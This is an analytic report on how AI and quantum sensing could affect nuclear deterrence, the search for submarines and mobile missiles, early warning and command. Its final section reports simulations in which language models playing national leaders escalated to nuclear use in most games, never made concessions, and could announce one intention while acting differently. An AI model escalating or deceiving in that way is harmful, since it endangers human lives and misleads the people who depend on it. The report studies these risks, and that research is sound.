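Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, tackled a related contest between hiding and finding. Their subject is how easily a state could build its first nuclear weapons in secret, so their index doesn't measure first-strike stability, but they too had to assign values to AI. The Relative Advantage Index is a subtraction:

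RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

P(t) stands for technologies that help a state hide a weapons programme at time t, such as 3D printing or AI that substitutes for scarce experts. D(t) stands for technologies that help others find the programme, such as satellite imagery and environmental sampling. A positive index means that the state hiding the programme has the advantage.

Allison and Herzog start P at 20 and D at 50 to reflect a consensus that detection is ahead. P then grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, at first doubling about every three years, every 25 months or every seven months, depending on the scenario. D rises by 5 in year three and by 4 in year seven, because detection has tended to improve in bursts after a crisis. A second curve converts the gap between P and D into a chance of detection, which never falls below 10%. They also assume 0.05 secret attempts a year, equivalent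 to ten capable states with a 0.5% chance each year.

Over ten years, this gives an expected 0.17 undetected attempts if P grows slowly, 0.26 if it grows at a medium rate and 0.40 if it grows fast. A "moonshot" programme of three larger and earlier improvements in detection cuts the first figure almost to zero and halves the second, but lowers the third only to 0.39. If states also try more often when they see that hiding has become easy, the figure for fast growth is 1.44 without the moonshot and 0.90 with it. Allison and Herzog conclude that better detection can cope with moderate progress in AI, but that very rapid progress calls for limiting the technology itself or reducing the reasons to want a bomb.

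That conclusion depends heavily on the numbers Allison and Herzog chose. Even after the moonshot, D stops at 82 while P can rise to 120, so detection must fall behind once growth is fast enough. By the article's own formulas, starting P at 30 instead of 20 raises the slow-growth result from 0.17 to about 0.27, as much as moving to the medium-growth scenario does, although detection still starts well ahead. The slow scenario also assumes that AI levels off at about the ability of a capable graduate student, which models have since passed. Allison and Herzog present the index as a heuristic, not a forecast, and have published a tool that lets readers change the inputs. Changing them shows which assumptions drive the result, but the index can't show that detection is 30 points ahead of concealment, because neither quantity has a unit.

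RAND's STREAM (Systematic Technology Reconnaissance, Evaluation, and Adoption Methodology) relies on expert judgement instead of growth curves. The analyst Marina Favaro applied it to space and cyber technologies from the viewpoint of Britain and its allies, and described the results for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Ten experts scored each technology on its likely effects over ten years and on the barriers to adopting it. Favaro combined the scores into five factors: how mature the technology is, how fast it is developing, how much it adds to military capability, how hard it is to counter, and how likely it is to destabilise a crisis. The five technologies with the highest totals across these factors were cyberattacks trained by AI, hypersonic missiles, satellites that manoeuvre close to other satellites, anti-satellite missiles, and satellite jammers.

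Favaro recognised that simple addition is a weak point and suggested that a more advanced model could do better. In the worked example, the effects of detection and command failure can't simply be added. With all missiles hidden and command reliable, the index is 1.87. Finding three quarters of the missiles lowers it to 0.94, and halving the reliability of command, with every missile still hidden, lowers it to 0.79. Adding the two falls would push the index below zero, but the model gives 0.51 for both changes combined.

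Favaro also found signs that experts are susceptible to hype. They could decline to score a technology they didn't know well, yet all ten scored hypersonic missiles, perhaps because the press had covered them so widely. She suspected that missile specialists would have been less impressed. Choosing different factors could reorder the whole list. She intended this, because countries define strategic stability differently, but a government could choose factors that made its rival's technology look the most dangerous.

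Favaro's next study, *Weapons of Mass Distortion* (2021), used machine learning to explore which technologies were most likely to push a crisis past the nuclear threshold, according to the European Leadership Network. In a talk shortly before it appeared, Favaro said it grouped ten technologies into four clusters. BASIC (2024), a British think tank, rated 22 technological trends by their influence on arms control, using verbal grades such as "somewhat influential", which it gave to solid-state batteries. Officials can use grades like these to decide where to look first, but negotiators can't use them to work out how much of one technology to trade for another.

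### Questions instead of scores

Chyba's framework consists of eleven questions along three axes and uses no numbers. The first axis is how fast a technology advances and spreads, including whether rivals can see the advances and whether diplomats can keep up. The second is its effect on deterrence and defence, such as whether a rival could mistake its use for preparation for a first strike. The third is its direct effect on decisions in a crisis, including whether it would shorten the time to decide and whether it would create the conditions for "normal accidents", which are failures in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and too fast for people to intervene.

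If hypersonic glide vehicles, which manoeuvre through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound, are destabilising, it may be because their manoeuvring can conceal their targets until the last few minutes. China might then mistake an attack on conventional forces for one on nuclear forces and fire its nuclear weapons. Commentators have worried that glide vehicles would leave China less time to respond, but the Chinese nuclear expert Li Bin has pointed out that a warhead from an American submarine 4,000 kilometres away already arrives in about 14 minutes. An index that included only flight time would have missed the risk of China mistaking the target.

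The framework also shows that a technology's effects can depend on where a state deploys it. Multiple warheads make missiles in vulnerable silos a tempting target. They do not do so for missiles on submarines that nobody can find, though even there they may increase the enemy's fear of being attacked. Chyba offers no way to combine the framework's answers when they conflict.

Krause and colleagues, of the Livermore laboratory and the University of California, simplified the existing literature into three mechanisms. A technology can give a state a real or perceived advantage, change states' uncertainty about each other, or affect their ability to communicate. They then applied these mechanisms to hypersonic weapons, quantum technology and AI in Russia and China, using sources up to 2024.

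The same technology can have different effects in different countries. Russia's hypersonic weapons add little to its ability to destroy American nuclear forces, because its older missiles can already get through American defences. A Chinese hypersonic weapon that first entered orbit could approach from directions that American radars don't cover. AI might make Russia's arsenal easier to protect, which would strengthen mutual deterrence, whereas many Chinese commentators expect AI to erode stability. China's sense that it is behind in AI could make it either cautious or reckless. Krause and colleagues therefore doubt that analysts should start from a technology's characteristics, as most of them do. A score for "AI" or "hypersonics" in general has the same defect, because it ignores these differences between countries.

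The brief also reports a wargame in which players with both a cyber weapon and a vulnerability in their own nuclear command system became overconfident. Some used the weapon to make up for the vulnerability. Some were prepared to rely on automation and "dead hand" orders, which would launch a retaliation even if the leadership were gone, to send a stronger signal. In the model, a government that doubts its command system only stands to lose more if struck, whereas the players changed the system itself in a way that made accidents more likely.

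### Whether ranges are enough

One reply is that an exact value for d is unnecessary, because a range may be enough if all of it lies on one side of a threshold. With the attacker's allocation fixed at 70%, the index stays above 1 until d reaches about 0.72 if p is 0.8, or about 0.82 if p is 0.6. An analyst confident that d lies between 0.2 and 0.5 could say that neither side would gain by going first.

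China's experience offers some support for thinking in thresholds. *Living with Uncertainty* (Wu 2020) used a simplified exchange model to test whether China could have retaliated after a Soviet first strike in 1984 or an American one in 2000 or 2010. Wu found China's ability to do so "far from assured" and inferred that China sets a very low standard for effective deterrence. His earlier article, *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013), described this as "first strike uncertainty". China did not need to be sure that it could retaliate, as long as its enemy could not be confident of destroying every weapon. But there was still a threshold, because the enemy's uncertainty had to be high enough to deter an attack.

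Whether a small force passes such a test depends on more than a range for d. Suppose an attacker has a 95% chance of finding each of 20 single-warhead missiles and destroys every one it finds. If the searches are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one missile survives. If a single program finds either all of them or none, that chance is only 5%, even though d is the same in both cases.

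Thresholds can also depend on modelling choices unrelated to the technology. The 0.72 threshold exists only because the attacker wastes warheads on missiles he hasn't located. If he fires only at missiles he has located, he uses 2.1 warheads on each and destroys about 2.9 enemy warheads, so the index is below 1 for any d above zero.

Small errors in estimating d matter too. In Canavan's version with the option of peace, and with the allocation again fixed at 70%, if d is 0.75, a government should strike first only if it puts the chance of an enemy attack above about 85%. If d is 0.9, that threshold falls to about 6%. An analyst who could narrow d to that range would have done very well, but still couldn't tell a fairly safe balance from a very dangerous one.

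Averages also hide the worst outcomes. When the attacker will find either every missile or none, the index of 0.55 suggests a strong temptation to strike first. But the attacker also faces a one-in-four chance of receiving all 3,000 enemy warheads in reply, which alone would deter many leaders. Durkalec and colleagues doubt that technology will often be decisive. They distinguish five nuclear decisions in an escalating conflict, from whether to send a nuclear signal to whether to begin an all-out war, and expect the same combination of technologies to encourage restraint at one point and escalation at another. Political, legal, moral and emotional factors may outweigh the effects of technology.

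Ranges work when they are narrow compared with the distance to the threshold, as they often were for missile accuracy. For AI and quantum sensing, a range wide enough to account for decoys, unseen updates and common failures will usually include both safe and dangerous values. The model can still show which unknowns matter most. In this example, d matters more as it approaches 1, and doubts about command can undo the benefit of well-hidden missiles. Nobody should use the model to certify that a particular technology is safe or to set a ceiling on d in a treaty.

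### What this implies for treaties

Negotiators have dealt with hidden quantities before. The 1991 START treaty, for example, used fixed warhead numbers instead of a true count. For surveillance, Chyba suggests that states could limit satellites, whose numbers and orbits are easy to verify. Better software can extract more information from each image, but it can't show what is on a road when no satellite is overhead to photograph it. Fetter and Sankaran report that a constellation of 21 SkySats, which are small commercial imaging satellites, passes over a given target about six times a day, and that its operator planned to expand and upgrade it to provide up to 30 passes. A limit on satellites would therefore put some limit on d, even if nobody knew its exact value.

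A limit on the total number of satellites would constrain surveillance only loosely, because drones and ground sensors could fill some of the gaps. It might also stop a state from building the more robust command links that Fetter and Sankaran describe, since most satellites in the largest constellations carry communications. Exempting communications satellites would avoid this, but other states would then have to be sure that none of those satellites carried a camera. A US administration would also have to persuade Congress to give up some chance of destroying an enemy's missiles before launch.

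In *Ceci N'Est Pas Une Nuke?*, Nelson (2025) argues that new military technologies are more likely to strengthen defences and ease mutual fear if they spread widely and if arms control focuses on the qualities of weapons rather than their quantities. For surveillance, such a limit might restrict how often satellites pass over the same area.

AI offers no obvious stand-in of this kind. Chyba finds it hard to imagine any plausible inspection regime for AI, because it is already too widespread. States can still agree to keep AI out of a particular task, which doesn't require anyone to estimate d or p. A rule that only people may order a nuclear launch means the same thing however good the software is or becomes. The weakness of such a limit is that a rival has to believe it. If a government promises not to use its satellites and software against hidden missiles, but its rival assumes that d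 is 0.95, the rival will still put its cost of being struck at 0.66 and prepare accordingly.

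## AI and quantum sensing in the search for hidden nuclear forces

The model above used an assumed value for d, the chance that an attacker locates a given missile. In practice, d depends on which signals reveal submarines and missile trucks, how far those signals travel and how quickly an attacker can act on them. Better sensors detect weaker signals, and better software extracts more information from the signals already collected.

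### What a search has to achieve

To strike a mobile missile launcher, an attacker must detect an object, classify it as a launcher rather than a lorry, and track it as it moves. The attacker must also pass its position to a weapon soon enough that the launcher is still there when the weapon arrives. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, attribute the survival of hidden forces largely to the difficulty of finding them and tracking them for long enough to strike them.

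Delay makes a moving launcher harder to find because the area to be searched grows with the square of the time elapsed. A launcher driving at 40 km/h can be anywhere within 20 km after 30 minutes, roughly the flight time of a land-based missile between the United States and Russia or China. That is a circle of about 1,250 square kilometres, though the launcher may have to keep to roads. If the missile takes only 14 minutes, as one fired from a nearby submarine might, the circle shrinks to about 270 square kilometres. UCS (2009), an American scientists' group, summarises a paper in which Chinese authors likewise argue that shorter flight times reduce the effective mobility of China's missiles.

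An attacker can avoid having to track mobile launchers by striking before they disperse. Fetter and Sankaran point out that satellites unable to follow a launcher through the countryside might still detect crews preparing to leave their base, which could tempt a government that already expects war to strike first.

### Submarines

Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies listen for submarines instead. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the sea distorts it and adds noise. In late 2025, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that nuclear submarines are so hard to hear that they sometimes collide underwater.

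Submarines used to be easier to track. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. But according to Winter-Levy, the Navy's tracking was never good enough for a disarming strike.

AI could help most by combining faint readings from sonar, magnetic detectors, radar satellites and intercepted messages. If two independent sensors each raise a false alarm over one patch of sea in a thousand, both will raise one over the same patch only one time in a million, so an alarm from both is much stronger evidence than an alarm from one. AI could also direct underwater drones towards a suspected contact and help them follow it. But combining data only helps where at least one sensor picks up some trace of a submarine, and most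 of the ocean is out of range of any sensor.

Some analysts hope that radar satellites could detect a submarine's wake. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a fast, shallow submarine raises surface waves of 10 to 20 centimetres. A radar satellite might detect these in its sharpest mode, but its operators can use that mode only if they already know where to look. When the satellite scans large areas, its resolution is about ten times worse. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres produces no detectable waves.

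Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, proposes a large radar constellation to detect submarine wakes. More satellites would provide more chances to see a wake, but a submarine that stays slow and deep doesn't leave one. He also proposes satellites carrying lidar, which uses pulses of light and doesn't need a wake. He writes that certain frequencies can detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface, though only in clear weather. He accepts that satellites would reveal positions only briefly and that underwater drones would have to do the tracking. Fetter and Sankaran think such a drone would need nuclear power to match a missile submarine's speed and endurance.

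### Quantum sensors under water

A steel hull becomes magnetised and distorts the Earth's magnetic field around it. Navies have looked for this distortion since the Second World War, and they reduce the magnetism of their own submarines to avoid detection. One of the oldest quantum sensors, the SQUID (superconducting quantum interference device), dates from 1964 and can measure fields 50 billion times weaker than the Earth's. Gravimeters measure tiny changes in gravity instead. Fetter and Sankaran give these detection ranges:

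| Sensor | What it detects | Range against a missile submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional magnetometer | Magnetism of the hull | A few hundred metres |
| SQUID, 1,000 times more sensitive | Magnetism of the hull | A few kilometres |
| Quantum magnetometer at the theoretical limit | Magnetism of the hull | Perhaps 10 kilometres |
| Quantum gravimeter | Uneven mass of the submarine | About 300 metres |

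All the quantum figures are calculations, not results from trials at sea, and they are optimistic. The Earth's magnetic field fluctuates by many orders of magnitude more than the smallest signal a SQUID can register, and a system on a moving aircraft or drone would have to filter out those fluctuations.

Detection range grows slowly with sensitivity because a submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance. A sensor must be eight times more sensitive to double its range, and a thousand times more sensitive to increase it tenfold. For the same reason, reducing a submarine's magnetism has a limited benefit: removing 99% of it shortens the detection range by a factor of less than five. Gravity is harder to disguise, but a submerged submarine weighs the same as the water it displaces, so a gravimeter can detect only the uneven distribution of mass inside the hull. This signal also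 fades quickly with distance.

American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean and stay within range of targets in Russia. A drone aircraft flying at 120 km/h with a sensor that reaches 5 kilometres to either side sweeps about 29,000 square kilometres a day. Covering the whole patrol area once a day would take about 10,000 of these drones in the air at all times, or 100,000 slower underwater drones. Even then, a submarine moving at 5 knots could be more than 200 kilometres away by the next pass. If 1,000 fixed sensors were used to watch the whole area continuously, each would need a range of about 310 kilometres. Because a submarine's magnetic signal weakens with the cube of distance, that would require a magnetometer some 240,000 times more sensitive than one with a range of 5 kilometres, which is more than any plausible software improvement could provide.

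A small area is much easier to search. If a country's submarines stayed within a million square kilometres of sea, 35 such drones could sweep it every day. Winter-Levy notes that Russian and Chinese submarines generally operate near home, where their own forces and undersea sensors can protect them. The main obstacle there would be getting drones past those defences. Fetter and Sankaran also think magnetometers could be useful at choke points such as the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines, although a submarine could release hundreds or thousands of cheap magnetic decoys.

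Quantum sensors are more promising for navigation. Fetter and Sankaran think they will probably become practical within 10 to 20 years. They would help submarines stay hidden, but they could also give warheads that can steer in their final phase an accuracy of a few metres. If accuracy improves tenfold, a warhead with a thousandth of the explosive yield has the same chance of destroying a hardened silo. An attack on American missile silos might then kill 10,000 to 40,000 people instead of 1 to 7 million, which could make leaders more willing to consider one.

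### Mobile missiles on land

Searchers have more options on land. Ordinary imaging satellites need daylight and fairly clear skies, which they get about 30% of the time over land. Fetter and Sankaran checked the 2021 weather at four American submarine and bomber bases and found that all four would have been visible at the same time for only 64 of the year's 8,760 hours. Radar works at night and through cloud. One kind produces detailed images of the ground, and another detects moving vehicles.

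In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 large radar satellites for tracking missile launchers. The system would have cost $66–95 billion to build and run for 20 years, and could have imaged a given place at one-metre resolution only 20–40% of the time. Raising that to 75% would have taken 88 satellites.

In *Hide and Seek* (2021), a doctoral thesis at MIT, MacDonald modelled both tracking and attacking mobile missile launchers. He designed satellite constellations and ran randomised simulations of how often they would detect launchers. He then modelled the attacker's uncertainty about each launcher's position and worked out how to cover the resulting area with warheads. He found that tracking was feasible with 50 or more satellites, depending on conditions, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars. But countermeasures that were cheap or already available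 could defeat such a system, and he concluded that it was unlikely to seriously threaten mobile missiles.

Radar satellites have since become much cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE builds them for $5–10 million each, compared with about $1 billion for each extra satellite in the 2007 study. Each small satellite surveys only about a hundredth of the area, so equal coverage would still cost $0.5–1 billion. The larger gain is that a hundred small satellites pass over a given road far more often than one large one. Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands of them could watch the Earth's surface persistently. So no law of physics keeps d low for missile trucks the way the cube law does for submarines.

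A searcher with that many images would need AI to examine them. The US military has used machine learning on drone footage since 2017 through Project Maven, and has researched ways of spotting North Korean launch preparations in satellite images. Winter-Levy calls the search for launchers a classic case of recognising patterns in a large dataset. China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives foreign programmers pictures for training their models.

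Launchers are so rare that even a low error rate could produce mostly false alarms. Fetter and Sankaran cite an estimate that a program which mistakes just 0.01% of other vehicles for launchers could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. This implies about a million other vehicles per launcher, so the error rate would have to fall to one in a million for half the alarms to be real. Tracking suspected launchers for longer would help, because civilian vehicles don't return to a missile base at night.

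The enemy will also try to deceive the software. In 2021, a US Air Force program for recognising missiles performed well until its testers changed the viewing angle. It was then right 25% of the time while reporting 90% success. Image recognition has improved a great deal since, but an enemy can change conditions on purpose. Experiments have also shown that it is possible to build images that fool a neural network without access to its code or training data. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile launcher that looked exactly like a common lorry. No classifier could identify such a vehicle by its appearance, so the searcher would have to rely on its route, escorts or radio signals.

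The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) expects mobile launchers to become vulnerable before submarines do, because swarms of reconnaissance drones, combined with satellite and electronic data, could reveal their locations. A government that found such drones deep inside its airspace during a crisis might mistake them for the start of an attack.

Even without these tools, it is uncertain how many Chinese missiles would survive an attack. Wu found China's ability to retaliate far from assured, but his model stops at 2010, before most of the current build-up. Prawdzik (2023), in *Wargame Report*, found that China's larger and more varied arsenal made its retaliatory force more survivable in two wargames held in 2022 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Wargames are better evidence of how people might use an arsenal than of how many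 missiles would escape a search. Still, the result is plausible because a larger arsenal gives an attacker more launchers to find.

### Could AI end secure retaliation?

Several writers think better detection of hidden nuclear forces could weaken deterrence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists making missiles and submarines easier to locate among the ways AI might undermine deterrence. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan warns that a government could become less confident in its ability to retaliate if an adversary could reliably locate its submerged submarines.

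Pimpale, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, gives the most detailed argument, which rests more on lower costs than on new sensors. In his longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he describes the main technologies as already known but too expensive or too slow to deploy on the necessary scale. He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and manufacturing military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The country leading in AI could then afford radar constellations, underwater drones and space-based interceptors at the same time, while its rival still paid the old prices for countermeasures.

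A tenfold saving would be hard to reach, judging by Pimpale's own figures. At two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, research and development accounts for 28–48% of spending, and administration and sales for another 21–22%. If AI eliminated all of this, costs would still be between a third and a half of their present level. The rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing and parts, where Pimpale also expects costs to fall. For example, a star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out its orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its physical components may cost only a few thousand. Yet in his illustration of affordable missile defence, the price of an interceptor falls from $10 million to $100,000, a hundredfold drop.

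An attacker would need those interceptors to stop any missiles that survived. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) estimates that a space-based defence would require several thousand to tens of thousands of them, at an upfront cost of tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, plus replacements as they fall out of orbit. Cheaper production would reduce the cost, but it would not overcome the highly effective countermeasures that Stein and colleagues think Russia and China could easily deploy.

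Pimpale also believes that accurate low-yield warheads could reduce the deaths from a first strike to tens of thousands, which would make leaders less reluctant to order one. Fetter and Sankaran give a similar figure, but only for attacks on silos. They put the toll of a comprehensive attack at several million, because bomber bases and buried command posts would still require large warheads.

Speed is a stronger argument than cost. Construction of the first US Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is due to serve until late in the century. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that if AI greatly accelerates science, new ways of defeating such systems could arrive faster than anyone can modify the systems. A navy can change its patrol routes or buy decoys sooner than it can replace a submarine, but these measures only help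 if it knows what the new threat is.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably survive because a disarming strike has to be almost perfect. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. If each search succeeds or fails independently, an attacker that wanted a 95% chance of finding all of 10 submarines and 100 mobile launchers would need a success rate of about 99.95% per target. If one AI system does all the searching, the strike's success depends on that system being right. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were, and nobody could fully test such a report without starting the war.

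The side hiding its forces has cheap responses besides decoys and jamming. Lalwani mentions nets over roads, and Winter-Levy suggests driving faster. Winter-Levy also cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who worked through the likely moves and countermoves at sea and expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

For Pimpale to be right, one country would need a large lead in AI and the factories to turn it into tens of thousands of satellites, drones and interceptors. Its rival would have to respond too slowly or at too high a cost, and the attacker's leaders would have to trust an operation that nobody had rehearsed. Finding submarines in the open ocean would also require either a huge fleet of drones or a signal detectable from much further away than a submarine's magnetic field. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are right only if the weaker side notices the threat and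 adapts in time, which the Soviet navy was slow to do. The evidence favours them on submarines in the open ocean. It supports them less on mobile launchers, and least when a country has few launchers, because the attacker then needs fewer successful searches.

### Does it matter who has the advantage?

Kroenig (2021), in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, thinks this debate should start with states' aims. He argues that states use technology to pursue aims they already have, so its effect depends on which state gains the advantage. He regards the United States and its allies as defenders of the existing order who would use better weapons to deter attacks. In his view, Russia and China want to change that order, and the main danger is that new technology would encourage them to attack an American ally, starting a regional war that could turn nuclear.

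He also rejects the idea that a government which fears losing its weapons must use them. It has other choices in a crisis, and starting a nuclear war is the riskiest option. He does not accept that equal forces lead to peace, either. Parity leaves both sides unsure who would win, which makes bargaining harder, while clear superiority may discourage the weaker side from fighting.

Kroenig's view depends on American restraint being real and lasting, and on the United States keeping its technological lead. It would also be more reassuring if the weaker side believed in that restraint. In 2022 Russia and China jointly denounced American plans for "high-precision non-nuclear weapons for disarming strikes". Governments act on such fears whatever Washington intends. Kroenig cites a dataset in which Moscow started 13 of the 17 Cold War crises between the Soviet Union and its nuclear-armed opponents,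 and he gives Cuba as an example of Soviet provocation. But worry about the survival of Soviet forces appears to have helped cause the Cuban crisis, so the tally doesn't show that American superiority was harmless.

### What others could see and limit

Satellites are the easiest part of a search system to count, and MacDonald's threshold of about 50 large radar satellites gives a rough idea of where a limit might matter. Small commercial radar satellites complicate any such limit. Several companies are launching them for civilian customers, and their images also help governments check that others are keeping to arms control agreements.

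A fleet of 10,000 drone aircraft over the ocean would be impossible to hide, and so would regular patrols by ships and planes. This makes it possible to limit where they go, as proposed protected patrol zones would. Underwater drones and seabed sensors are harder to monitor because the sea hides them, as it hides submarines. A large array would still need ships to lay and maintain it, but outsiders might not be able to tell a military array from a scientific one. They also could not judge the quality of a magnetometer inside an aircraft.

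Outsiders cannot see the software that combines the data. This matters less for submarines in the open ocean, because finding them would also require large numbers of drones or sensors. Mobile missiles are more vulnerable to hidden progress in software, because many of the satellites that the software would use are already in orbit.

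## AI in nuclear warning, command and launch decisions

A missile that can survive a first strike deters an attacker only if its owner can learn of the attack, decide what to do and send an order. In the worked example above, unreliable command alone nearly halved the stability index. AI could help at almost every step between the first warning and the order, but it could also introduce errors that nobody notices in time.

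American doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions. Shanahan, a general who once directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, lists them as managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions, and directing the forces once the president has decided. Leaders would have days or weeks to deliberate in some scenarios, but only minutes if they wanted to launch before incoming missiles arrived.

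### Detecting a launch and judging whether it is real

American warning systems already detect and track possible missile launches semi-automatically, but human operators interpret the results, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026). In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile, so that operators deal with fewer false tracks. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or spot odd readings that point to a faulty sensor. Faulty equipment has caused several nuclear false alarms.

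All these tools compare new signals with old ones, so they are least reliable when something happens for the first time. A new type of missile has no earlier launches to match. No one has data from a nuclear war either, so programmers must train warning software partly on simulations. The Arms Control Association warns that a program trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks might learn patterns that exist only in the simulations. It could then mistake a conventional strike, or a single nuclear explosion meant as a demonstration, for the start of an all-out attack. An enemy who secretly altered the training data could cause similar mistakes.

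Even with very good detection, a warning may be false. Suppose a system catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 100,000, or about once in 270 years. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm on that day has a 9% chance of being real. In a crisis that raises the daily chance of attack to one in a thousand, the same alarm has a 99% chance of being real. Software that cut false alarms tenfold would raise the 9% to about 50%. These figures are invented, but the chance that an alarm is real depends heavily on how likely an attack was beforehand, which radar cannot measure. Agahi likewise thinks AI may detect launches well but lack the political and military context needed to tell whether they are a threat.

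On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, concluded that the computer was wrong and did not pass the warning up the chain of command, according to Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) in *Out of the Loop*. They worry that the next officer in his position might trust the machine. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much, could cancel out the benefit of better software. If a system produces ten false alarms in a decade and officers recognise 95% of them, an average of half an alarm gets through. If new software produces only two, but officers trust it more and recognise only half, an average of one gets through.

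### VRYAN and the 1983 war scare

A computer program from the same period influenced the Soviet government's thinking about nuclear war but did not control any weapons. The KGB, the Soviet security service, used VRYAN (a Russian acronym for "sudden nuclear missile attack") to assess the risk of an American first strike. The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* dates the program to 1979 and says it used military, political and economic indicators.

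Much of the public information about VRYAN comes from a declassified 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB). The program was meant to measure the balance of strength objectively and to warn when the Soviet Union had fallen so far behind that a pre-emptive Soviet attack might be justified. Its database held more than 40,000 weighted elements, and the report describes the Soviets as "highly dependent" on it during the war scare, as quoted in Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*.

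VRYAN's output was only as objective as its data. Schwartz and Horowitz, drawing on the 1990 report, write that the Soviets fed it selected information that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggression. From 1981 Soviet intelligence also ran a collection programme, RYAN, to look for signs of an attack, and officers whose job is to report such signs will usually find some. A KGB catalogue from 1984–85 listed 292 possible indicators, some concerning such things as the White House car park, according to the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*.

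In November 1983 the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during Able Archer, a NATO nuclear exercise. Schwartz and Horowitz think VRYAN's bias contributed to the scare. Historians disagree about how dangerous the scare was. Fischer (1997), in a study published by the CIA, judged that the Soviet fear was probably genuine and not propaganda.

An error in such a program matters most near the threshold for striking first, which was about 14% in the three-warhead example. If a program put the chance of an enemy attack at 20% when it was really 10%, striking first would wrongly appear better than waiting. Modern AI could process far more data than VRYAN did, but if people chose the data in the same way, it would have the same bias. The bias could also be harder to find, because a neural network has no readable list of how much each fact counts.

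### Options and strike plans

If officers believe a warning, they have to give the head of state options. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues for using AI to help prepare them. A president with only a few minutes cannot think carefully about alternatives, but a decision-support tool might estimate the military effects and civilian deaths of several responses designed for that attack. Hours of discussion with expert advisers might still produce a better result, but a president facing incoming missiles would not have time for that.

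This is a fair comparison if the tool's estimates are sound and the president can tell when they aren't. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that commanders under pressure may receive an algorithm-generated menu of responses that leaves out more creative ones. If the menu has no option to wait for more evidence, a hurried president may not think to ask for it. A neural network can also rank options without giving reasons that an adviser could check. Even if it gave reasons, checking them would use up the time the tool had saved. Faster planning may not leave more time to think if the other side also plans faster.

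Planning software could also start a nuclear crisis during a conventional war. Armed forces use some of the same command posts and communications for conventional and nuclear operations. In its paper on the human "in the loop", the Arms Control Association describes how a program with incomplete data might recommend a conventional strike on a site that also serves the enemy's nuclear command. The enemy could mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack. Military staff normally check plans for this danger, but they may miss it if both the planning software and the weapons act partly on their own.

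The US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets in its 2026 war against Iran, which made targeting much faster. On 28 February, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi cites the strike as a warning about AI-generated assessments based on intelligence that nobody has properly verified.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

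Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could draft options or assess an opponent's intentions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash behaved as leaders of fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

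On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one and revealed the change only to the side that had chosen the action.

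In 95% of games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use or higher. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

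Payne's scale places a threat of strategic attack above the use of tactical weapons, so the first row of figures may include games in which a model only made threats. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war. In both of its cases, it chose a lower level and the accident rule raised that to all-out war. Gemini chose all-out war once.

The models rarely backed down. None chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, and the mildest action they took, a return to the starting positions, made up 6.9% of their choices. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

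The rules of the game partly explain this. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so concessions led towards defeat. The number of people killed did not affect the score. The instructions also gave one of the two leaders a high tolerance for risk, and some told the aggressor that its opportunity might not come again. No humans played the same scenarios, so the results do not show that people would have been more restrained. However, Payne mentions an earlier experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

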